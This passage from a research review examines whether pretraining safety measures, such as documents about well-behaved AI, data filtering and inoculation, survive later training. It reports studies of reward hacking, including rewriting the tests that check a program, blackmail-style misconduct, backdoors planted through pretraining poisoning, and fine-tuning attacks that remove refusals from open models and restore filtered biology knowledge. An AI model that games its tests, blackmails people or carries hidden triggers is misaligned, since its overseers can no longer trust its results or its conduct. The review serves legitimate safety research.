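| 3 | Yes | High-quality examples of harmless conduct |
| 4 | Yes | Answers about the model's values and beliefs |

Kutasov and colleagues then trained all four versions in environments that reward harmless behaviour. They report that the benefits of the documents and the better SFT data persisted on the blackmail-style tests, on questions about the constitution and on an automated audit of the model's conduct. Version 1, the control, also became more aligned during the run, but the other versions kept an advantage over it.

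Only the comparison between versions 1 and 2 isolates the effect of the documents, because the other two versions also received different SFT data. However, version 1 received less training than version 2, because the team didn't replace the documents with neutral text.

The team chose these environments because they were the most likely to reduce misalignment. This gave the control a good chance to catch up, but it made the experiment an easy test of whether the gain would survive training, because the rewards didn't favour conduct that the constitution forbids. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that encourage cheating. They also found that reinforcement learning improved the model's recall of the constitution but not its answers to open questions about its values, so better recall was not a sign of better alignment.

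The choice of environments affects how quickly a control catches up. In a separate experiment based on Claude Sonnet 4, the team added tool definitions and more varied system prompts to its harmlessness environments. Scores on the blackmail-style tests then improved faster, even though the tools were not useful for the tasks. A gap that remains after training on a narrow set of environments might therefore be smaller after training on a broader set.

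Anthropic saw larger gains than OpenAI with a similar amount of text. Its full set had a little over 300 million tokens, and OpenAI's had 340 million. OpenAI's documents were about various AIs in high-stakes dilemmas, while many of Anthropic's described Claude itself and the principles behind its conduct. Anthropic's model also started with a high blackmail rate, which left more room for improvement. The two studies agree on their most similar test, the blackmail scenario, where OpenAI's version with aligned documents did best too.

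### Training against a preference model

Anthropic's harmlessness run doesn't show what classic RLHF would do. No public experiment appears to have put both a model with a pretraining safety measure and a matched control through SFT and then RLHF. The closest is an earlier Anthropic study by Hu, Wright and colleagues, *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, such as rewriting the tests that check a program.

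The team trained one copy of a Haiku base model on documents that described Claude as a model that never reward hacks, a second on documents that described it as one that always does, and a third on neither. The documents discussed reward hacking without giving examples of a model doing it. Before post-training, the first copy hacked on 2.9% of a set of office-style tasks, the second on 7.2% and the third on 4.1%.

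Hu and colleagues then trained some copies with reinforcement learning, using a preference model to score answers for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and others with supervised training. The copies trained on documents against reward hacking still hacked less than the control after reinforcement learning, but not after supervised training. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning preserved more of the effect because it trains the model on its own answers, whereas supervised training teaches it to imitate answers from another source. They expect that using both in sequence, as is usual, would leave less of the effect than either alone.

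Their experiment also included the earlier measurement that OpenAI's lacked. They gave copies a simple round of reinforcement learning that rewarded only the format of the answer, then ran the same tests as after the fuller training. The effects of the documents were clear after the format training and much weaker after the realistic kinds of training, so at least part of the gain faded here. However, the starting gain was small, only 1.2 percentage points on the office-style tasks, so any estimate of the share that remained is very uncertain.

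A difference between models can also appear only after further training. In another of their experiments, none of the models reasoned much about how to maximise reward after supervised training for helpfulness. The researchers then trained them in an environment that rewarded hacks. All the models hacked more, but those that had been trained on documents in favour of reward hacking reasoned about reward much more often than the others.

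In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) studied the compassion documents described earlier under two kinds of post-training data. They used either SFT on 5,000 examples or reinforcement learning on 1,500 prompts, with a reward model scoring three answers to each prompt. The first column of scores measures compassion towards animals, and the second measures moral reasoning in uncertain situations. Values marked "about" combine the paper's separate English and non-English scores.

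| Training after the documents | Compassion, all languages | Moral reasoning, three languages |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 44% | not tested |
| SFT on general helpfulness | about 26% | 52.3% |
| SFT on coding | about 53% | 51.2% |
| Reinforcement learning on general helpfulness | 15.4% | 28.0% |
| Reinforcement learning on coding | 30.3% | 25.9% |

The paper concludes that coding data preserve compassion much better than helpfulness data. That holds for SFT, but after reinforcement learning even the model trained on coding had lost about 14 points. Scores for general moral reasoning were about half as high after reinforcement learning as after SFT, whichever data the models used, so these short runs may have made their answers worse overall without specifically changing their values. The two reinforcement learning runs also used different reward models, so the difference between them can't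 be attributed to the data alone. Every model had been trained on the compassion documents, so the experiment can't show how much of the documents' benefit over an untreated model survived.

### Rewards that ignore or oppose the documents

In the trading-ship experiment by Baines and colleagues, the reward fit two motives equally well, because the crew that the charter favoured in training was also the cheapest. After reinforcement learning without written-out reasoning, the charter documents had much less effect than after SFT, and every version chose the cheaper crew by a small majority.

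When the model wrote out its reasoning, the charter documents gave a moderate advantage before reinforcement learning, and 256 steps of reinforcement learning reduced it slightly. The model often used the charter to narrow its options, sometimes quoting phrases it had seen only in the documents, and then chose the cheaper crew anyway. It retained its knowledge of the charter better than its inclination to follow it. The setup was unusual because the team trained a base model on the documents and then added the resulting weight changes to a finished assistant. The control's documents also totaled only 50 million tokens, compared with 190 million for the charter documents. Adding the documents before ordinary post-training might give a different result.

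Rewards for an unrelated task can be less damaging. In the experiment by Lu and colleagues, the rewarded task involved greatest common divisors, and safety text helped preserve refusals. But that text was much closer to the refusal test than the charter documents were to a choice between crews.

*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, 2026) uses the harshest rewards, training a model to give dangerous advice. Real training data may reward bad conduct by accident, and the team wanted to keep that conduct from spreading. They first trained a 120-billion-parameter base model on 300 million tokens of text about a "quarantine" mode, marked by a newly invented token, in which AIs may misbehave while remaining well behaved everywhere else. During reinforcement learning, the system prompt placed the model in quarantine, and a judge model gave higher scores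 to more dangerous answers. The team then tested the model with the token removed.

Without protection, the misalignment rate rose almost to its maximum, including on tests unrelated to the advice. With documents covering several kinds of misconduct, the rate stayed near zero outside quarantine in every repeat of the reinforcement learning. Inoculation prompting, which asks for bad advice during training, failed to contain the misconduct in at least one repeat. Documents that used the same token for harmless habits, such as relating every question to baking, also failed, so the content of the documents mattered.

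The protection was less reliable when the reward also depended on following detailed format instructions. The model then misbehaved more outside quarantine if a test question included similar instructions, and inoculation prompting worked better. Related experiments with SFT suggest that the recipe is hard to transfer. It wasn't consistently effective for a 30-billion-parameter model and gave mixed results for a 550-billion-parameter one. Increasing the documents for the 120-billion-parameter model from 300 million to 1.8 billion tokens made it behave worse.

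The method also needs the developer to quarantine the model whenever the rewards may be bad. An attacker has no reason to do so, and O'Brien and colleagues did not claim that the documents would protect a model whose training prompts omit the token.

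## Explanations of why some gains last and others fade

A biology filter on pretraining data still had an effect after 10,000 steps of adversarial fine-tuning, while 164 contrary examples overturned what a model had learned from 190 million tokens about a charter. Researchers have proposed several explanations for such differences. Most come from experiments on other questions, so we have to infer what each predicts for a safety measure in pretraining.

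### Precise facts and simple habits

O'Brien and colleagues speculate that filtering training data works on knowledge but not on propensities. In their account, precise knowledge comes from a small subset of the training documents, so a filter that catches those documents keeps the model from learning it. A propensity, such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests, does not require precise knowledge, so there is no small set of documents to filter out. They offer this explanation to reconcile their results with two earlier experiments, in which removing toxic or harmful text sometimes made the finished models less robust.

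The same reasoning extends easily to later training, although O'Brien and colleagues don't make that claim. An attacker who wants to restore a missing fact has to supply it, while restoring a habit only requires making the model favor a response it can already give. As a rough measure of the difference, the right answer to a four-option question carries at most two bits of information, so the 868 corrected questions in WMDP-Bio carry up to 1,736 bits, and the biology behind them carries far more. For a model that can already write both answers and refusals, "comply with every request" is close to a single yes-or-no choice. This would explain why 64 harmful examples were enough to break the refusals of a 70-billion-parameter model.

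The charter experiment supports the same idea within one model. The contrary examples reversed the model's choice of crews, but it could still recall the charter.

Some behavioural gains do last, although the hypothesis that propensities are easy to change implies that they should be fragile. About four-fifths of the gap produced by documents about well-behaved AI survived SFT and DPO, and most of the gap produced by the full Safety Pretraining recipe survived training on mathematics problems. These gains probably lasted because neither round of later training taught the opposite behaviour. When Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their models on dangerous medical advice, the documents gave no protection. A habit can therefore be easy to reverse on purpose without fading by itself, and the hypothesis fits attacks better than it fits ordinary post-training.

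Some knowledge is harder to exclude than other knowledge. Filtering did not stop the genome model Evo 2 from learning about the virulence of influenza viruses, probably because other genomes contain the same patterns. Replacing individual medical tokens delayed relearning far longer than removing whole medical documents, which makes sense if medical facts also appear in documents on other subjects. How specific the missing material is, and how few documents contain it, may matter more than whether it counts as knowledge or propensity.

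### A thin layer over old abilities

An older explanation starts from what post-training does to a model. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023), Jain, Kirk and colleagues asked whether fine-tuning deletes an ability or merely hides it, using small models whose abilities they could control. They pretrained one model to count letters in a string, nearly always the letter *a*, then fine-tuned it to count *b* on strings that always contained exactly one more *b* than *a*. The model could get every answer right by counting *a* as before and adding one.

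After fine-tuning, the model seemed to have lost its ability to count *a*s. When Jain and colleagues removed between 5 and 15 neurons, it counted *a*s well again and became worse at counting *b*s. They could also still recover the number of *a*s from the middle of the network using a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations. They call the small part that fine-tuning added a wrapper.

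They tested the idea on more natural text with models that write short children's stories. They trained some models to write stories with plot twists, fine-tuned them to stop, and then retrained them to write twists again. The comparison model had never trained on stories with twists. The table shows the share of stories with a twist during retraining, for the two fine-tuned models that started at the same rate as the comparison model.

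| Model | Start | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twists trained away, higher learning rate | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Twists trained away, lower learning rate | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| No twists in pretraining | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

The three models behaved alike before retraining and were close again after 3,000 steps, but they changed at different speeds. The published percentages are probably rough, since nearly all are multiples of one-sixteenth, which suggests that some are based on as few as 16 stories. But in all six versions of the fine-tuning that Jain and colleagues tried, the fine-tuned model was ahead of the comparison model at both 30 and 300 steps.

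The wrapper view predicts that what a base model learned will return once later training disturbs the wrapper. This fits the filtering results, where the base model learned little that could return. It also fits the Safety Pretraining results unusually well, since a little mathematics training returned both the control and the intervention model to roughly the attack success rates of their own base models.

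The wrapper view is less helpful for documents about good conduct, because Jain and colleagues studied abilities. A model that has read about well-behaved AIs can still describe an AI that lies, so it has both abilities, and the wrapper view doesn't explain which it will use by default. The thickness of the wrapper also depends on the strength of the later training. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned at a tenth or a hundredth of the average pretraining learning rate. At the higher rate, the change sometimes went deeper, especially when the data offered no shortcut such as adding one. Long reinforcement learning runs might also change more than a thin layer, but these experiments did not include any.

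### The pull of the larger dataset

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calls the return to pretraining behaviour "elasticity" and gives a mathematical argument for it. The argument treats a language model as a program for compressing text. A standard coding method needs −log₂ p bits to store a token the model gives probability p, so a token with probability one-half takes one bit and a token with probability 1/1,024 takes ten. Lowering the training loss is therefore the same as making the compressed file smaller. A model of limited size can't compress everything equally well, and it saves the most space overall by fitting the patterns of its largest dataset first.

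Suppose a model compresses three datasets together. D₁ is the pretraining text, D₂ is the much smaller alignment data, and D₃ is a still smaller dataset that someone adds later. Let k be the size of D₁ divided by the size of D₂, and let l be the size of D₃ divided by the size of D₂. Ji and colleagues measure how badly the model compresses D₁ and D₂ with two quantities, γ₁ and γ₂, which rise as compression gets worse. Their main theorem is

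dγ₂/dl = Θ( k · dγ₁/dl )

The symbol Θ means that the two sides are equal up to a constant factor. As D₃ grows, the model fits both older datasets less well, but its fit to the alignment data worsens about k times as fast. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end. The same force stretches both, and the weaker spring stretches more. In their version, the size of a dataset plays the part of the spring's stiffness:

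size of D₁ × change in distance from D₁ ≈ size of D₂ × change in distance from D₂

Distance here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the dataset's. For SmolLM3, k is about 300, so a little further fine-tuning would move the model hundreds of times as far from its post-training data as from its pretraining text.

Ji and colleagues tested two consequences of the theory. The first is that a model should resist alignment. They saved copies of a model at three points during SFT and had each copy write answers to new prompts. They then trained earlier copies on later copies' answers, and vice versa. Training later copies on earlier copies' answers gave a lower loss in all 27 comparisons, across three models and three datasets, although the losses in the closest comparison were 0.1719 and 0.1721. This is indirect evidence, because the two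 directions used different text, and the earlier copies' answers may have been easier to predict.

The second consequence is that a well-aligned model should rebound. Ji and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe answers, then on between 100 and 2,000 unsafe ones. They repeated the test with positive and negative film reviews. Models trained on more safe answers or positive reviews started out better, but they declined faster and fell below the others before levelling off. The rebound was stronger in larger models, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and in models with more pretraining, from 2 to 3 trillion tokens. But the unsafe answers taught the opposite of the safe ones, so the models may have been learning the new data rather than returning to their earlier behaviour. Fine-tuning on harmless data would have distinguished these possibilities better.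 Ji and colleagues also say they lacked the resources to test elasticity across the whole cycle of pretraining and alignment.

Elasticity seems to favour safety measures in pretraining, since the model is supposed to drift back towards pretraining text. This is plausible for a filter, because the remaining corpus lacks the dangerous material, so drifting back towards it would not restore that material. Ji and colleagues mention cleaning the pretraining data as an effective approach, but consider it too expensive. The biology filter later turned out to need little extra computation.

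A model that drifts back towards its pretraining text should keep the gain from added documents only if those documents outweigh the competing text on the same subject. Tice and colleagues added about 5.5 billion tokens of documents, more than the 4 billion tokens of conversations in their SFT stage but only about 1% of the corpus. These documents may well have outweighed the competing text, since few web pages describe an AI choosing whether to deceive its operators. The compassion documents totalled only about 5 million tokens, added to a model that had already trained on trillions, and their effect faded.

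Differences in token count cannot fully explain which gains last, because the examples that reversed the effect of the charter documents contained far fewer tokens than the documents did. The theorem also ignores the order of training, because it describes a model that compresses all its datasets together. Harmless training does not always restore old behaviour either, since the model that Tice and colleagues had trained on documents about misaligned AIs did not revert.

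### Learning the same thing earlier

Another explanation is that how a model stores what it learns depends on when it learns it. Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, using models of 135 million and 1 billion parameters. They pretrained the smaller models on about 10 billion tokens of web text, taught them either music or instruction following, and then fine-tuned them on 200 million tokens of something else. The researchers varied how much of the music or instruction data they also mixed into pretraining, from none to one full pass.

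In the first experiment, every model trained on the music data until it stopped improving, then trained on chemistry. Mixing music data into pretraining made almost no difference to the loss on music right after the music training. But after the chemistry training, the models that had seen more music in pretraining had forgotten less of it. A developer who tested the models only before the chemistry training would have missed this benefit.

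Those models had also seen more music in total, so Feng and colleagues ran a second experiment with a fixed amount. Each model saw every music token once, either during pretraining or afterwards. Moving more of the music into pretraining made the models worse at music immediately after the second stage, but Feng and colleagues report that it consistently lowered their music loss after the chemistry training. The result after chemistry alone would favour putting all the music into pretraining, yet they conclude that the best split lies between the two extremes. That conclusion makes most sense if a developer cares about performance both before and after the later fine-tuning.

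They then changed the settings of both later stages and tried all four combinations of target and later subject. Early exposure improved the trade-off between remembering the old subject and learning the new one in every combination, and the 1-billion-parameter models showed a similar pattern. In the smaller models, the trade-off improved further when post-training mixed in 1% ordinary web text or used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training.

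Feng and colleagues explain the result with a simplified network that multiplies its input by two matrices in turn. Some of the network's features matter for every task, and others matter only for the target. The strength of each target-only feature is the product of two weights. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the other, so neither changes if both are zero. Pretraining without the target data leaves these features at zero. Post-training can then learn the target only by changing the shared features, and later fine-tuning reverses those changes. If pretraining includes a share α of target data in which a target-only feature has strength β, the feature's effective strength is αβ. When αβ is large enough, the model learns the feature early. Later fine-tuning on another subject does not use the feature, so the feature stays unchanged.

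Weights in a real network are rarely exactly zero, so post-training can build some new features. The experiments also measured how well models predict text about music or examples of instructions, not whether they refuse harmful requests. The later stages used only supervised training. Still, the first experiment closely resembles what happened to the Safety Pretraining models, where the benefit of early practice at refusing appeared only after the mathematics training.

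Other evidence on timing is mixed. The documents that Tice and colleagues spread throughout pretraining kept more of their effect than those added late, but there were also many more of the spread-out documents. Lu and colleagues held the amount of safety text fixed and found protection only when it came last. Both of their placements followed a long stretch of ordinary pretraining, though, so neither was early in Feng and colleagues' sense.

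Sam and colleagues tested whether the timing of safety measures affected their models' internal activations. They fitted a linear probe to the final layer's activations for 500 safe and 500 unsafe web pages. They then scored the probe on other pages by the probability that it ranks a random unsafe page above a random safe one. The probe did better when the safety measures had started earlier, in both the base and instruction-tuned models. The improvement was slight without warning tokens and clearer with them.

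This suggests that early safety data gives a model a clearer internal distinction between safe and harmful text. But a model with warning tokens has to predict them near harmful text, so its final layer needs that distinction to do well in training. A clear distinction also did not guarantee the safest behaviour, since a model may recognise harmful text and still continue it. With warning tokens, starting safety data at the beginning of pretraining gave the best probe results, but starting after 20% of pretraining gave the safest models under ordinary sampling after the mathematics training.

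### Recognising harm before refusing it

Safety Pretraining and the 4chan paper both suggest that a model may need to understand harmful behaviour to resist it. This would explain why models trained only on safe pages did so badly, and why DPO reduced toxicity more in the model that had trained on 4chan posts than in the one that hadn't.

Unlike the others, this explanation concerns how well later training works. If it is right, a model with some exposure to harmful text may look worse at first and then gain more from safety training. The documents about misaligned AIs had this effect only when Tice and colleagues added them throughout pretraining, so the amount or timing of exposure must also matter, or the model must learn what is wrong with the behaviour.

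O'Brien and colleagues accept the idea for propensities but not for knowledge. Rathi and Radford's refusal tests partly support this view, because they suggest that a model can learn to refuse a filtered subject just by detecting that it is unfamiliar. But the document-filtered model also refused many harmless questions, so unfamiliarity is an unreliable signal even for knowledge.

### Planted faults

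A fault planted in pretraining data is useful to an attacker only if the developer's post-training fails to remove it. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) planted four kinds of fault in 0.1% of the pretraining data for models of up to 7 billion parameters, then used SFT and DPO to train the models for helpfulness and safety.

| Planted behaviour | Needs a trigger phrase | Still measurable after SFT and DPO |
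|---|---|---|
| Writing gibberish | Yes | Yes |
| Repeating the text of the prompt | Yes | Yes |
| Favouring one product or false claim over another | No | Yes |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | No |

Three of these faults are propensities that lasted, which is more evidence against the idea that propensities fade by themselves. The trigger phrase doesn't explain the pattern, since the fault that disappeared had one and the bias towards products and claims lasted without one. The harmful compliance differs from the other faults because safety training directly taught the models to answer such requests differently. Post-training included no comparable training against favouring one brand of printer over another.

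The failure is harder to interpret than the successes because Zhang and colleagues could not reliably measure the faults in the base models. Safety training may have removed the harmful compliance, or the models may never have learned it properly. The trigger still changed the models' answers to harmful requests and often made those answers incoherent.

### Telling the explanations apart

Several of these explanations can be true together. The biology results, for example, fit the precise-knowledge hypothesis, the wrapper view and elasticity equally well. The predictions of these explanations differ more clearly in cases researchers have not yet tested.

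| Explanation | When a gain should last | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Precise knowledge | When undoing it requires much specific information | One general habit takes as long to restore as hundreds of separate facts |
| Thin layer | When it is already in the base model | Harmless fine-tuning leaves a finished model far from its own base model's behaviour |
| Elasticity | When the text behind it outweighs the text against it | The same documents in the same amount last longer in one position than in another |
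| Early exposure | When the model first learns it early | Position makes no difference once the amount is equal |
| Recognising harm | When later safety training can build on it | Learning to identify harm doesn't increase the effect of safety training |

The elasticity and early-exposure explanations conflict most directly. To test them against each other, researchers could add equal amounts of the same alignment documents at the beginning of pretraining, throughout it or at the end, and repeat this with a larger amount. They would then give every model the same post-training and fine-tune copies on harmless data and on examples that contradict the documents. If only the amount matters, retention should be the same for all three positions at each amount. If early exposure matters, the effect of early documents should last longer, even when late documents give better results in the base model.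 Asking each model the same two-option questions at every stage would also show whether harmless fine-tuning moves its answers back towards those of its base model, as the wrapper view predicts.

A second experiment could separate the effect of precision from that of the distinction between knowledge and propensity. Researchers would invent one fact, several hundred unrelated facts, one general habit, and several hundred habits that each apply in a different situation. They would leave these out of one model's pretraining and count the examples needed to teach it each set. If the hundreds of habits take about as many examples as the hundreds of facts, the amount of information is what matters. Testing recognition requires another model, trained on text that identifies harmful conduct without showing how a good assistant responds. That model should start no safer than the control but improve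 more during safety training.

The models that Feng and colleagues used are cheap enough for the experiment on facts and habits. The experiment on alignment documents probably needs larger models, since the charter documents had no effect on a 4-billion-parameter model. Testing three positions and two amounts requires six models, plus a control. Training all seven twice would cost about $490,000 at the $35,000 per model that Tice and colleagues paid.

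## What released models and developers' reports show

Companies that train large models for release seldom train an unfiltered version for comparison, and they publish little about their pretraining data. Stella Biderman, one of the Deep Ignorance researchers, told Fortune (2025) that companies "could absolutely do this, and who knows if they do it", referring to data filtering. She attributed the secrecy to competition and copyright concerns. The available reports mostly show how dangerous a finished model is, or how dangerous someone could make it, rather than how much filtering contributed to its safety.

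### OpenAI's attack on gpt-oss

OpenAI released the weights of two reasoning models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that OpenAI filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, especially dangerous biology. It reused its filters from GPT-4o, an earlier closed model, to remove material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) adds that OpenAI cut several biology-related datasets roughly in half. Neither document explains how the CBRN filters work or how much text they removed.

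Wallace and colleagues then tried to make the most dangerous version of the larger model that an outsider plausibly could. They assumed a skilled attacker with good reinforcement learning software, relevant data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million H100 chip-hours. At two to three dollars an hour, a million dollars would buy between 16% and 24% of that, whereas the Deep Ignorance attack used about 0.2% as many chip-hours as pretraining. However, the million dollars is an assumed budget, and the team deliberately shared only high-level details of its own runs, so outsiders can't compare the two attacks by steps or tokens.

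The attack used further reinforcement learning. One part rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without harming its general ability. Another trained it to do biology tasks while browsing the web. The table shows how the resulting model did on four internal biology tests and on external tests from SecureBio, a non-profit.

| Test | Compared with OpenAI's o3 | Compared with other open models | Compared with human experts |
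|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers about biological threats | Worse | About equal | Better |
| Unwritten laboratory knowledge | One point better | About equal to the best | Below the experts' consensus answers |
| Finding errors in published protocols | Worse | Slightly better | Worse |
| Finding errors in unpublished protocols | Worse | Clearly better | Worse |
| SecureBio's tests, on average | About equal | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 | Not reported |

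Wallace and colleagues tested a near-final version of gpt-oss. The model card reports results for the released version, which o3 also outperformed on unwritten laboratory knowledge. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High", the level at which a model gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. It concluded that gpt-oss was also below this level after the attack, which contributed to its decision to publish the weights.

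Wallace and colleagues didn't fine-tune the other open models in the same way, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could do with those models and overestimated the extra risk from releasing gpt-oss. But the comparison also depends on which models are already public, and they warn that a series of small advances could reach a dangerous level without any one release standing out.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method under a nondisclosure agreement. OpenAI accepted only suggestions that it could carry out within 14 business days. According to METR (2025), the company at least partly addressed all six of the reviewers' most urgent recommendations. For example, it corrected a test of laboratory protocols that had overestimated performance, and added training data more like that test. OpenAI told METR that it had decided in advance which scores would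 count as "High", but it has not shared or published them. Outsiders can therefore see that the model scored below o3 on most tests, but not how close it came to "High".

### What the attack leaves open about the filter

The attack measured the combined effect of everything OpenAI had done, including the filter, the model's size and its post-training. Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and giving the model a browser. Teaching the model new biology added less, which could mean that there was little to restore after filtering, that the filter's effect was hard to reverse, or that the attackers' training data were too limited.

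OpenAI could have tested its filter more directly by continuing pretraining on the documents the filter had removed, then repeating the tests. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that this might have raised the model's abilities further than reinforcement learning did. The Deep Ignorance attack used papers on the subject that that study's filter targeted, which made it narrower but a better test of filtering.

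The browser also makes the result harder to interpret, because looking up a paper can make up for knowledge that filtering removed, as the abstracts did for the Deep Ignorance models. Kyle O'Brien, who led that work, has since warned that filtering alone can't make open models safe, because attackers can supply the missing material by fine-tuning or in the prompt. O'Brien worries that companies are treating it as a robust solution, and expects even aggressive filtering to stop working as models improve.

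Wallace and colleagues made one comparison that concerns the pretraining data, between gpt-oss and OpenAI's o4-mini. The two models do about equally well on general tests, but OpenAI had halved the biology data only for gpt-oss. After the team trained both models to stop refusing, using the same data, they reached similar scores in biology too. Halving the biology data therefore seems to have made little difference.

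The team suggests that an attacker might also gain little by adding more biology text to gpt-oss. That may be true of the halved datasets, since the model had already seen half of each. It doesn't follow for the documents the CBRN filter removed, because a model may learn a subject well from half the usual text and still know very little about a subject its developer left out. The paper also doesn't establish whether o4-mini's pretraining included the CBRN filter. If it did, the comparison contains no unfiltered model.

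OpenAI later reused the worst-case result for gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models that classify text according to a written policy, because it had fine-tuned them from gpt-oss without adding biology or cybersecurity data. This is reasonable for the models' knowledge, since harmless fine-tuning didn't restore the missing biology in the Deep Ignorance models. A developer that had added scientific papers to the fine-tuning data would need a new test.

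### Anthropic's filtered and unfiltered pairs

Two weeks after the gpt-oss release, Anthropic reported an experiment with the opposite design, a matched control but no attack. For *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) pretrained pairs of models from scratch, one on ordinary data and one on data without documents that a classifier had marked as harmful CBRN content. They drew the filtered data from a larger pool so that both models would see the same number of examples without repeating documents.

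They measured harmful knowledge with multiple-choice questions from WMDP. Accuracy fell from 33.7% without the filter to 30.8% with it. The post describes this as a 33% reduction because random guessing would score 25%:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 ≈ 33%

Both descriptions are correct, but the headline number is easy to misread because the filter removed a third of an advantage over guessing that was already small. Even the unfiltered model answered only about one question in three correctly. This result isn't directly comparable with the drop of 8 or 9 points in the Deep Ignorance models, because the models, questions and filters were different.

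Chen and colleagues tried several thresholds for removing documents and reported their main result for one that lowered the WMDP score without significantly harming general ability. Choosing a threshold with the same tests that measure success can make a filter look slightly better than it is. The stated uncertainty of 0.4 points on each score doesn't account for this.

The post gives more detail about the filter than OpenAI's documents do. The team compared six kinds of classifier on documents written by language models. A large model given written instructions did best, with an F1 score of 0.96 (F1 combines the share of harmful documents a classifier finds with the share of its flags that are correct). A much smaller fine-tuned model scored 0.94 and needed little enough compute to run on the whole corpus. When the team used the large model to recheck the documents the small one had flagged,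 the combined filter slightly raised the WMDP score, which it was meant to lower. Chen and colleagues suspect that real web pages differ too much from the artificial test documents. A developer that publishes only its classifier's accuracy has therefore not shown that its filter works.

The post doesn't say what share of documents the filter removed, exactly how large the "medium" models were, or whether any released version of Claude used the filter. The team tested the models straight after pretraining, with a few example questions in the prompt, and left their resistance to fine-tuning for future work. The 33% is therefore the gap before fine-tuning, and there is no later measurement to show how much of it remains.

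### Model reports from 2026

Meta has attributed the strong refusals of Muse Spark, a closed model it released in April 2026, to pretraining filters, post-training and system-level safeguards. The filters could plausibly have contributed, since a filter helped in Rathi and Radford's refusal tests, but safety training alone could also produce such high refusal rates.

The knowledge tests show no sign of a large effect from filtering. In Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026), Muse Spark scores 88.4% on WMDP-Bio, compared with 88.7% for GPT-5.4 and 90.1% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The filter may have targeted narrower material than this test covers, or the model may have learned the answers in later training or worked them out from biology the filter let through. OpenAI and Google may also have filtered their data, in which case similar scores would not show whether filtering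 works.

Meta also judged that Muse Spark probably reached its "high risk" level for chemical and biological threats before safeguards. The filter acts during pretraining, so the assessed model would already have had whatever protection the filter gave. Meta lowered the risk to an acceptable level with refusals, detection of persistent misuse, and monitoring. Someone with a copy of the weights could remove or avoid all of these safeguards.

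Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) describes a 30-billion-parameter open model that Meta distilled from the Muse family and released in August. Meta rates the model's chemical and biological risk as moderate or lower in its model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B*. For an open model, such a rating is most informative if it also covers copies that attackers have fine-tuned. No open-weight language model from 2026 appears to have been released with a published test of whether fine-tuning can restore knowledge filtered from its training data, so the gpt-oss test remains the closest example from a major developer.

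### Evo 2 and its missing viruses

Outside researchers have tested filtering more directly in Evo 2, an open genome model. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) describes how the developers trained it on 9 trillion base pairs of DNA but left out viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including humans, other animals and plants). The exclusion had a clear effect at first. When the developers asked the model for human virus sequences, it produced only random DNA, according to BioNews.

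Meta and OpenAI removed text from their training data, and text often repeats the same fact in many places, whereas Evo 2's developers could exclude whole branches of the viral family tree. Fine-tuning still restored part of the missing ability. In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned one copy of Evo 2 on viruses that infect humans and another on viruses that infect bacteria. The second copy was a control for how much a model improves from further training on viruses of any kind.

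The copy trained on human viruses became better at predicting the sequences of unseen human viruses, although its advantage over the control on those viruses was not statistically significant. It also predicted the effects of mutations in an unfamiliar virus somewhat better than chance, which neither the original model nor the control did, but a specialised tool was much better. Black and colleagues tested only prediction, so their results don't show whether the model could design a working virus.

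In the other test, from *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, recovery depended on how closely the new viruses were related to those in the fine-tuning data. The model quickly learned to predict close relatives, but improved much less, or not at all, on more distant ones. Fine-tuning also brought its predictions about mutations closer to those of a model whose developers had not excluded such viruses. That model was trained on proteins rather than DNA, so the comparison can't show how well an unfiltered Evo 2 would have done.

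Some of this probably applies to language models. Attackers may need only a sample of the excluded material if the rest follows similar patterns, and they can often find the material themselves. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* concludes from the two Evo 2 studies that excluding public data slows or deters misuse of an open model but doesn't prevent it. The exact amount of fine-tuning doesn't carry over to language models, because related genomes resemble each other in ways that a virology paper and a biology textbook do not.

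Black and colleagues also question whether an average score is the right measure of danger. A model that usually fails but occasionally produces something new and dangerous may be a greater risk than one with better average predictions, because someone who means harm can discard the failures. Language model tests that report only average accuracy have the same problem.

### Disclosures that would allow a comparison

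The three best-documented cases each lack something that another has.

| | gpt-oss | Anthropic's pairs | Evo 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer removed | CBRN text, amount not stated | CBRN text, amount not stated | Viruses that infect eukaryotes |
| Filtering method | Reused from GPT-4o, not described | Described in detail | Exclusion by type of virus |
| Matched unfiltered model | No | Yes | No |
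| Fine-tuning attack | By the developer, on biology tasks with a browser | No | By outside teams, on viruses of the excluded kind |

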